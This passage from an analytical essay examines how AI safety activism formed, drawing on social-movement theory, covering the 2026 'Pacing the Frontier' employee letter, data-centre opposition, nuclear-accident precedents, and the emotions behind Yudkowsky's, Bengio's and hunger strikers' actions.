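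It would help to know when the organisers started work on the letter. If they had a draft before 21 July, the attack may have persuaded more people to sign, but it can't have been the original reason for the letter. Collecting more than 1,100 signatures from nearly a dozen firms in one week would be quick but possible, since the firms' staff could contact each other instantly.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Wang, writing in a student newspaper hostile to the campaign, alleges that they were part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists to exploit the attack. Wang's evidence includes the fact that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. This shows that experienced people with ties to effective altruism helped to run the letter, but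 not that the signatories' worries were insincere or that the organisers did anything unusual, since activists in most movements try to use events that support their case.

A rival theory is that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and let the non-profits present it so that it would look less like competitors agreeing to restrain trade. The Astral Codex Ten post, which is sympathetic to the letter, gives this a 30% chance. If the theory is true, some employees may have signed because they knew their employer approved, and the letter would be weaker evidence that shock or friendship led people to sign.

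### Earlier protests by AI workers

AI workers had organised several times before. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys their campaigns up to 2019, and *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* (Robins-Early) describes a smaller one from 2024.

| Action | Date | Who took part | Complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter against Project Maven | April 2018 | 3,000 Google employees | Google's work for the US military |
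| Google walkout | November 2018 | 20,000 employees and contractors | Sexual harassment and misconduct |
| "Right to warn" letter | June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Lack of safety oversight |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The world has no means of slowing AI research |

The protest against Project Maven is the closest to a moral shock. In March 2018, Google's employees found out that their company was working with the Department of Defense, which many of them considered wrong. The shock was information about their employer, which Jasper's definition allows. No AI system had done anything impressive or caused an accident. The employees knew who was responsible and had some power over the company, because it could not easily replace them. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

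Colleagues mattered in these protests too. *The Tech Revolt*, in The California Sunday Magazine, describes how workers circulated pledges on Google Docs, messaged each other on Slack and Signal, and talked quietly in the cafeteria. A shocked Google employee might already have worked beside someone in the movement. Belfield attributes the workers' successes to their shared culture and the scarcity of AI specialists. Scarcity better explains why managers listened than why people joined, but employees who could easily find another job also risked less by complaining.

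The walkout, the largest of these protests, was about the workers' own treatment. This fits the expectation that people respond most to burdens they bear themselves. But a single comparison is weak evidence, and a walkout at one huge company is hard to compare with a letter about extinction or military contracts.

The contrast between the two letters about AI's dangers is more puzzling. Only 13 people signed the 2024 letter, while more than 1,100 signed the 2026 one. Shock at the attack or at the pace of progress may explain part of the difference, but the risk of signing also explains part of it. The 2024 signatories criticised their own industry and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so employees had little to fear from signing.

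Some workers doubted that they could keep responding to one outrage after another. In August 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China, and protested again. Two employees told colleagues in an email that responding this way was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They wanted a more permanent safeguard than individual employees organising against whatever the company did next.

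### Data centres

People live near most of the data centers that AI companies need. They can object to the noise or the demand for electricity without having an opinion about whether machines will become smarter than people. They also have a specific data center to oppose, and often a planning meeting where they can speak against it.

Opposition to data centres was growing fast well before the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* cites a report by Data Center Watch, which found a "sharp escalation" in activism against data centres in the second quarter of 2025. Local activists were also increasingly coordinating. The report doesn't include the number of participants, so it can't show how much larger this opposition is than the protests outside AI companies. Those protests drew only dozens or a few hundred people at a time, and opposition to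 a single data centre could plausibly draw as many.

Most opponents of a data centre probably have no connection to AI safety, though many will know each other. They resemble the residents of two communities near Three Mile Island who formed practical alliances with others affected by the accident. Walsh's concept of suddenly imposed grievances explains this pattern well. The pattern gives less support to Jasper's claim that moral shocks can recruit strangers, because a neighbour who knocks on the door is a personal tie, even if she has never met an AI researcher.

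Nobody seems to have studied whether these people move on to AI safety. The only relevant figure is the maths teacher's estimate that about half of PauseAI Australia's recruits care much more about other complaints, including data centres, than about extinction.

The estimate is encouraging for PauseAI because it means that people with other complaints do join. But it is one volunteer's impression of a relatively small chapter, and it doesn't show what led them to join. Someone who worries about losing her job may have joined after trying ChatGPT, without having fought a data centre. The mix of motives also makes a membership count harder to interpret. If a chapter gained 40 members after a dispute over a data centre, perhaps only 20 of them would have much interest in preventing human extinction.

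Experience in one cause can carry over to another. At a meeting of PauseAI's national chapters, a representative who had campaigned on climate change recognised a risk in one proposal that AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, and gave examples of similar tricks by polluters. Former opponents of data centres could bring similar knowledge. They would also know how to get busy people to a planning meeting, which the early AI protesters had to learn.

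Few might make the move, for several reasons. A local campaign ends when the developer gives up or the building opens. If the company builds the same data centre in the next county, the residents have won, but someone worried about extinction has gained almost nothing. The two groups may also feel that they don't belong together. When Transformer published its guide, PauseAI members objected in the comments to the label "anti-AI" and quoted the group's claim that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Residents who only want to stop construction near their homes might find that awkward to hear.

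The AI safety movement may also have left others to organise these people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field preferred to work behind the scenes, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling the vacuum this created. If that is right, an opponent of a data centre is more likely to hear next from a politician than from PauseAI. A fair test would follow members of several local campaigns for a year after the decision on their data centre, and compare the campaigns that an AI safety group had contacted with those that none had.

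### Would a visible accident bring regulation?

People in AI safety often call a harmful but survivable accident a "warning shot". They have long hoped, with some embarrassment, that one would persuade governments to act. Three Mile Island is the main precedent. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear power plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and its report led to a major reorganisation of the agency that regulated nuclear power.

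Nobody died immediately at Three Mile Island, yet it received much more attention than earlier nuclear accidents in the United States that had killed people. Its effect therefore did not depend on how many people it hurt. Other circumstances added to its effect. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before. The accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week. The plant's owners also made reassuring statements that they later had to withdraw, and the public began to suspect that officials were hiding something.

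The attack on Hugging Face had some of these features. Perrigo called it the sort of warning shot that AI safety advocates had long worried about, and people had seen plenty of films about rogue machines. Wang reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and cited the attack as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill the same day. Wang also reports that both men had accepted donations from Anthropic. The donations might help explain their interest in AI safety, but not the timing of the bills.

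In September the politicians who had led the work on three state AI safety laws published an open letter asking the leading laboratories to agree among themselves on a way to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026). All of them had been working on the subject before the attack, so this was again an escalation by people already involved. They asked the companies to act voluntarily, which suggests that they did not expect new laws to arrive soon enough.

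The laws and reforms that followed Three Mile Island achieved less than their supporters hoped. The reorganised regulator often failed to inspect plants, and its staff sometimes lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed to change. The nuclear industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better. Reactor construction slowed in the 1980s, but mainly because of economic trends and rules that predated the accident.

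Three Mile Island is thus decent evidence that a visible accident can change opinion and produce some official response. It is weaker evidence that the response will make anyone safer, and it is only one case. The precedent is less encouraging still for recruitment, since most residents who opposed restarting the plant never joined a group. Quick government action might even reduce recruitment, because worried people could conclude that somebody was dealing with the problem.

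### Does a shock need a movement already in place?

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan. Huge protests followed in Germany, and within months the government had decided to close all the country's reactors. In an online argument about whether PauseAI's small protests were worthwhile, one participant used this case to defend them, arguing that Germany had a strong environmental movement that could organise people, whereas almost nothing happened in other countries. On this view, PauseAI needs to exist when a shock comes but does not need to start a mass movement by itself.

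The German case supports this well. On 12 March, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and a nearby nuclear plant. Organisers had planned the protest before the Fukushima accident, in response to a decision to keep Germany's reactors running for longer. Frightened residents of Stuttgart could therefore join a demonstration that weekend without anyone having to organise a new one. West Germany's reaction to Chernobyl in 1986 also built on protests that were already growing.

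The claim that almost nothing happened elsewhere is an exaggeration. Italians voted overwhelmingly against nuclear power in a June 2011 referendum, although campaigners had asked for the vote before the accident. In Japan, where the anti-nuclear movement had been much weaker, the biggest protests came more than a year later, when the government was restarting reactors. This suggests that people can build a movement after a shock, but that this takes time.

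Another participant in the argument about PauseAI disagreed that small early protests help. He had taken part in campaigns against an American bill on online copyright and against the rebuilding of Stuttgart's railway station, and thought both had grown large without years of small protests beforehand. He argued that a protest movement that goes many months without much growth will probably never grow, and that its failures may make people slightly more resistant to the cause.

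The railway protest is a poor example for him. Its weekly demonstrations began in late 2009 with a handful of people and took about a year to draw tens of thousands. As the first participant replied, the region also had a long history of environmental protest. But the objection about slow growth is a real difficulty for PauseAI, which took nearly three years to get from seven protesters in Brussels to a few hundred in London. Unlike Stuttgart's protesters, who had a construction site in the middle of their city, PauseAI has mostly had office buildings to protest at and a danger that people cannot see.

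If the German comparison holds for AI, the attack of July 2026 should have recruited more people than GPT-4 did, even if it upset fewer people. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Joep Meindertsma had no group to join, so he started PauseAI. By the summer of 2026, PauseAI held meetings in several countries that someone with the same fears could attend.

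## How did fear, urgency and anger shape what people did?

Prominent people in AI safety have written far more about fear and grief than about anger. But fear alone seldom explains what they did. Some had been afraid for years and changed course only when they began to think that something might work or that the danger was much closer.

### Four kinds of feeling

Jasper (2012), in *Las emociones y los movimientos sociales*, complains that researchers often generalise about "emotion" from a single kind of feeling. With Jeff Goodwin he had earlier sorted the emotions of protest into four groups, which Goodwin and Jasper describe roughly as follows:

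- **Reflex emotions**, such as surprise or a flash of anger, come and go quickly and show in the face and body.
- **Affects** are long-standing attachments and aversions, such as love, hatred, trust and respect.
- **Moral emotions** involve approval or disapproval, as in pride, shame and compassion.
- **Moods** have no particular object. People carry them from one place to another, and they make people more or less confident.

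Jasper later added urges, such as hunger and pain, which can crowd out everything else. In *Once more with Feeling*, a review of Jasper's 2018 book, Nassauer points out that the boundaries between his categories are blurred.

The scheme is useful here because "fear" and "anger" each cover several feelings. A person who reads about a new AI model may feel a jolt of fear that passes within hours, or a dread about their children's future that lasts for years and depends on love for them. Anger can be a burst of temper or settled indignation at a company, and only the indignation fits Jasper's idea of a moral shock.

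### Dread, anger and hope

Goodwin and Jasper think that dread can paralyse people, while anger can mobilise them if it has a target. This may be because people are usually angry at somebody who could behave differently, which gives them an idea of what to do. People who dread a vast, impersonal process have much less idea of what to do about it.

Dread can also move people to act. Jasper cites political scientists who found that anxious people break their routines, look for more information and think about it more carefully. Fear of AI might therefore first lead people to read, which would fit the large number of readers among AI safety's early recruits. Goodwin and Jasper also report the sociologist Jack Barbalet's view that fear can inspire action. Elites can usually do something about what frightens them, and in Barbalet's view they often respond with political and organisational changes.

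Jasper explains how painful feelings lead to action through the idea of a moral battery, a pair of emotions, one painful and one attractive, whose contrast moves people to act. The name comes from the two poles of an electric battery. Gay and lesbian activists, for example, offered people a way to turn shame into pride. Animal rights magazines alternated articles about mistreated animals with articles about happy, rescued ones, so readers could see what a rescue would achieve.

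The most general battery combines fear or suffering in the present with hope for the future. Jasper says the most successful organisers exaggerate both. Organisers also have to balance the two, because people who feel they are already winning may relax.

The AI safety movement has plenty of fear to draw on, but hope is harder to picture, because nobody can photograph an averted catastrophe the way an animal rights group can photograph a rescued dog. If Jasper is right, the movement's hope will have to come mostly from intermediate steps, such as a new law, a treaty or a change in public opinion. People will then probably act when one of these starts to look possible, even if they are no more frightened than before.

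### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky told LessWrong's readers that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and would almost certainly die. Because he thought survival was so unlikely, he suggested that people should try to help humanity "die with dignity". The headline announced this as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about the argument.

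He gave dignity a technical meaning, the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then

dignity = log<sub>2</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% earns as much dignity as one that raises it from 50% to 67%. The purpose was partly emotional. Somebody who expects to lose may find it hard to keep working, but can always earn a little more dignity.

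The main feelings were grief and resignation. Yudkowsky was scornful of the managers he expected to ignore every warning, but he did not ask anybody to confront them. He wanted people to continue honest research and avoid desperate schemes. He also doubted that a sharp shock would help, because frightened people do not start making more careful decisions.

Other movements have kept going without much hope of winning. Goodwin and Jasper cite research on Black civil rights protesters in the United States and peasant rebels in El Salvador, many of whom acted to claim their dignity whether or not they expected to succeed. These protesters and rebels took pride in defying their oppressors. Dignity as Yudkowsky described it came only from improving the odds and involved no opponent to defy, so there is less reason to expect it to move people.

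Some readers found the argument discouraging. One wrote that it had made them cry, and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds, but objects that this framing sounds "demotivating and depressing", at least to its author. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player who is behind does best to plan for drawing one.

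Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, warning that people who assume one convenient fact to keep their plan viable tend to assume another, until the plan works only in an imaginary world. The two sides agreed about the goal but disagreed about which state of mind helps people pursue it. Which one helps probably varies from person to person, a possibility also acknowledged in the reply.

### A lost tooth and a worldwide ban

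A year later, Yudkowsky (2023) expressed the same fear in TIME, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He quoted an email his partner sent two days after GPT-4's release, which described a surge of emotion at seeing the model do so well on standardised tests on the same day that a little girl lost a tooth. He wrote that people in his circle were grieving over children they thought would not get the chance to grow up.

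This time he also saw "a tiny flash of hope". Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause human extinction, they tended to answer that maybe nobody should build it. He had not heard such a sane reaction from the industry in 20 years.

There was also some anger, but it had no single target. He was contemptuous of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had boasted of making Google dance. Yet he described many AI researchers as trapped, because each believed that resigning would not stop the others. He wanted the rest of humanity to help the industry out of this position, and that sympathy probably tempered his anger.

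The article proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track sales of the chips that AI companies use and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Only governments could do any of this. The article did not suggest anything for ordinary readers to do, such as signing a petition or joining a group, and PauseAI's first protest was still almost two months away.

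In comments on the EA Forum's post about the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, people who already knew the arguments reacted in different ways. One reader broke down in tears and compared the feeling to the weeks before the first Covid-19 lockdowns. Another expected the article to alienate people and damage the field's credibility. Several argued about whether the article's passage on airstrikes was a call for war or described ordinary treaty enforcement.

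Hope seems to have changed what people did at MIRI. MIRI recalls that by December 2020 its leaders thought the research effort they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) later announced that its top priority would be public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

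MIRI's leaders were already very frightened in 2022, so fear alone does not explain their later turn to campaigning. By then they also had a plan they thought might work, as Jasper's moral batteries would suggest. A simpler explanation is that they had run out of promising research ideas and turned to what was left. Both could be true, but in 2022 losing hope in research had led Yudkowsky to resignation rather than campaigning.

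### Bengio's slow shock

Yoshua Bengio's account of his change of mind is unusually detailed. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction on encountering ChatGPT as "visceral", which sounds like a moral shock. But Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, remembers that he began by looking for the program's failures, and found some. He grew more impressed over the next month or two, and his concern built up gradually during the winter and spring. (He also objects to a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.)

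Years earlier he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally". At the time he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After GPT-4 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The argument had stayed much the same, so the shorter forecast was probably a major reason he came to feel what it meant.

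He felt something closer to guilt than to outrage. He found it painful to think that he might have contributed to something very destructive, and he included himself among the people racing ahead. He also wrote of his love for his 20-month-old grandchild. In Jasper's scheme, the first feeling is a moral emotion about his own conduct, and the second is a lasting attachment.

Goodwin and Jasper say that shame tends to cripple action. Bengio recognised the temptation to brush uncomfortable thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments, because people want to think well of themselves, and on some days he wished he could. He may have been able to act because he could change the direction of his research and his signature on the pause letter carried weight. Someone with the same feelings but no reputation would have had fewer ways to relieve them.

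He also advised against anger. He asked people on both sides to consider their own biases, and worried that polarised debate was making people frustrated and angry with their opponents. This is sensible advice for scientists who have to keep working together, but a protest group that followed it strictly would give up one of the feelings that Jasper thinks move people most.

### Two hunger strikes

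The anger is clearer in the protests of September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He called on the company's management, directors and employees to stop "reckless actions which are harming our society" and to repair the harm they had already done (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). He identified a present wrong, the people responsible for it and what they ought to do instead. Yudkowsky's and Bengio's writing mostly lacks these parts of a moral shock.

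Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. His statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, is less accusatory. He wrote that the race to build more powerful AI endangered people and their loved ones, and he asked DeepMind's staff to do everything they could to stop it.

Jasper mentions hunger strikes as a way for captives to use control of their own bodies against their captors. But these two men were not captives, and the companies could wait for them to go home. The strikes could pressure the companies only if people who worked there cared, which may be why both men appealed to employees as well as managers.

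That also limits how much anger the movement can use. Goodwin and Jasper observe that calling opponents evil may strengthen a group but makes it harder to deal with those opponents once they hear about it. AI safety campaigners often hope to persuade the people they protest against, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter the following summer.

The two texts by Yudkowsky, Bengio's essay and the hunger strikes compare as follows.

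| Text or protest | Main feelings | Target | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dying with dignity, April 2022 | Grief, resignation | Nobody in particular | Alignment researchers |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Grief, fear, a little hope | The race between companies | Governments |
| Bengio's essay, August 2023 | Pain over his own work, love for a grandchild | Himself and his field | AI researchers |
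| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Alarm, indignation | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The companies' managers and staff |

The demands were all addressed to people with power or expertise, so a stranger who shared the feelings would still have had to work out how to act on them.

### Does frightening people work?

Psychologists have tested many fear appeals, which are messages that stress a danger to change what people do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, a fear appeal shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who received the message ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

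The effect is modest, but it goes against the idea that frightening people usually paralyses them. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective, and when they recommended a single act rather than a repeated one. If this applies to AI, fear should be better at getting signatures than at getting people to monthly meetings.

Research on fear may not apply fully to AI safety, because much of it concerns health, where frightened people can reduce their own risk by booking a test or stopping smoking. No comparable step protects one person from a catastrophe caused by AI. A campaign can tell people that writing to a politician helps, but they have to trust that many others will write too.

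In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments on AI with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the bigger concern. The experiments measured worry, so they don't show whether anybody would have joined a group.

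Strong messages can also put people off. Jasper cites a study in which advertisements by the animal rights group PETA clashed with the basic beliefs of people in focus groups. Material that draws a few people into activism may annoy most others. A small movement could accept this if it only wanted recruits, but the AI safety movement also wants laws, which need much wider support.

One EA Forum commenter sent Yudkowsky's TIME article to four friends who were not involved in AI or effective altruism, to test their reactions. One friend found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour a drastic slowdown. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four people are far too few to show how the public would react, but the second reply suggests that a person can accept the warning while disliking the emotion.

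### When time seems short

Urgency is partly a belief about time, and it can change what people do even if they feel calm. Someone who thinks AI could become dangerous within three years has a reason to skip a doctorate and look for a safety job now, or to lobby a minister instead of building a local group.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a dramatic protest this year has a 1% chance of bringing about a good law. Building a membership organisation takes four years and has a 10% chance, provided that dangerous AI has not arrived first. If *h* is the chance that it arrives in any one year, then

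chance that the slow plan works = 10% × (1 − *h*)<sup>4</sup>

With *h* at 5%, the slow plan has about an 8% chance of success and is clearly better than the protest. With *h* at 50%, its chance falls to about 0.6% and the protest is better. The two are equal when *h* is about 44%, which means believing that dangerous AI is more likely than not to arrive within about 15 months.

On these figures, giving up on slow organising is justified only if human-level AI is expected very soon. Bengio's forecast is not short enough, since he gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which leaves at most a 10% chance that it arrives before a four-year project is finished. Different figures would change the threshold, and a group can combine the two plans, since a protest may also bring in members. But an organiser who says there is no time to build anything should be able to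 estimate roughly how much time is left.

People who are equally alarmed can also disagree about tactics. Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI before he and another former member founded Stop AI in 2024. Fortune reports that they favoured illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Both groups wanted to stop the development of advanced AI, so a sense of urgency alone cannot explain the split.

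A better clue is that Reichstadter took part in a protest for abortion rights in 2022, before he helped found Stop AI. He may therefore have already been willing to protest when he turned to AI.

During the hunger strike, he argued for consistency: "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." In the smoke experiment, calm companions had kept people from raising the alarm, but a man who refuses to eat is visibly not calm. The number of others who join him probably determines whether passers-by conclude that there is an emergency or only that he is unusual.

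Drastic action also carries a risk that frightened or angry people will go much further. Fortune reports that callers told police Stop AI's other co-founder had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. This is an allegation about one person, and it does not show that fear of AI caused the reported threat. Still, it gives protest groups a reason to say explicitly which tactics they reject.

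Commenters on the EA Forum raised a related problem about Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. One thought the proposal made sense for somebody at least 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put the chance below 20%. Another argued that anyone who knows most experts are far less certain should be wary of extreme action, even after making some allowance for their disagreement. This dispute was mainly about how likely the catastrophe was, which is separate from how soon it might come. Someone can think, for example, that disaster is almost certain but 50 years away.

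### Exhaustion

Goodwin and Jasper cite the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought people burn out because they start with unrealistic hopes and because movements demand too much of them. A short forecast could plausibly make both problems worse, since it encourages people to work as if they will soon be done. If the predicted date passes, they have to keep up a pace they chose for a short effort.

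Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he had worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, and that he had burned himself out to some degree. He was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

He presented this as a deliberate choice, and by his own measure it makes sense. An effort that doubles the odds of survival adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of survival if it starts at 50%, but only about one point if it starts at 1%. People convinced that the situation is nearly hopeless may therefore withdraw because of this reasoning as well as because they are tired, and an observer could easily mistake one reason for the other.

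Distress doesn't always lead people to withdraw. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI despite his grief. He later discussed the psychology of AI risk with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety (Meindertsma and Ivanov, in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*). Some people in the field evidently want such help, but this doesn't show how common exhaustion is or whether it is worse than in other demanding work.

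### Feelings learned after joining

A recruit who says "I was terrified" may be describing why they joined or what they came to feel afterwards. Most of the emotions described above come from people who were already deeply involved. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem since 2001, Reichstadter had helped found a protest group, and the reader who broke down over the TIME article was already on the EA Forum. Their cases can't show that fear or anger recruits people who weren't already involved.

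Bengio's fear is more likely to have led to his first substantial act for AI safety. But even he describes signing the pause letter before he describes reading more of the safety research and concluding that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. If events happened in that order, some of what he felt by August 2023 came from what he learned after signing.

Jasper also thinks that moral shocks are more often one step in a longer movement towards activism than a single leap into it, and that they clarify or activate people's values without changing them. Drawing on Deborah Gould's work, he adds that some shocks radicalize people who are already active. The fear that GPT-4 set off among long-standing members of AI safety would be a shock of this sort.

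Movements also teach their members which feelings to show. Goodwin and Jasper describe survivors of child abuse who encouraged one another to express anger, grief, shame and pride at their own conferences. When they claimed compensation as victims of crime, they had to show grief, fear and shame but not anger or pride. A researcher who saw only the compensation hearings would misjudge what they felt.

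In 2022 Yudkowsky advised people who needed to break down to do so in private or with a trusted friend, because wailing in public would associate belief in the danger of AI with people who could not control themselves. A year later he wrote about his family's grief in a widely read magazine. Gay and lesbian activists had changed in a similar way in 1986, when anger replaced the quiet dignity that their leaders had encouraged. In both cases people had strong feelings for some time before they showed them so openly.
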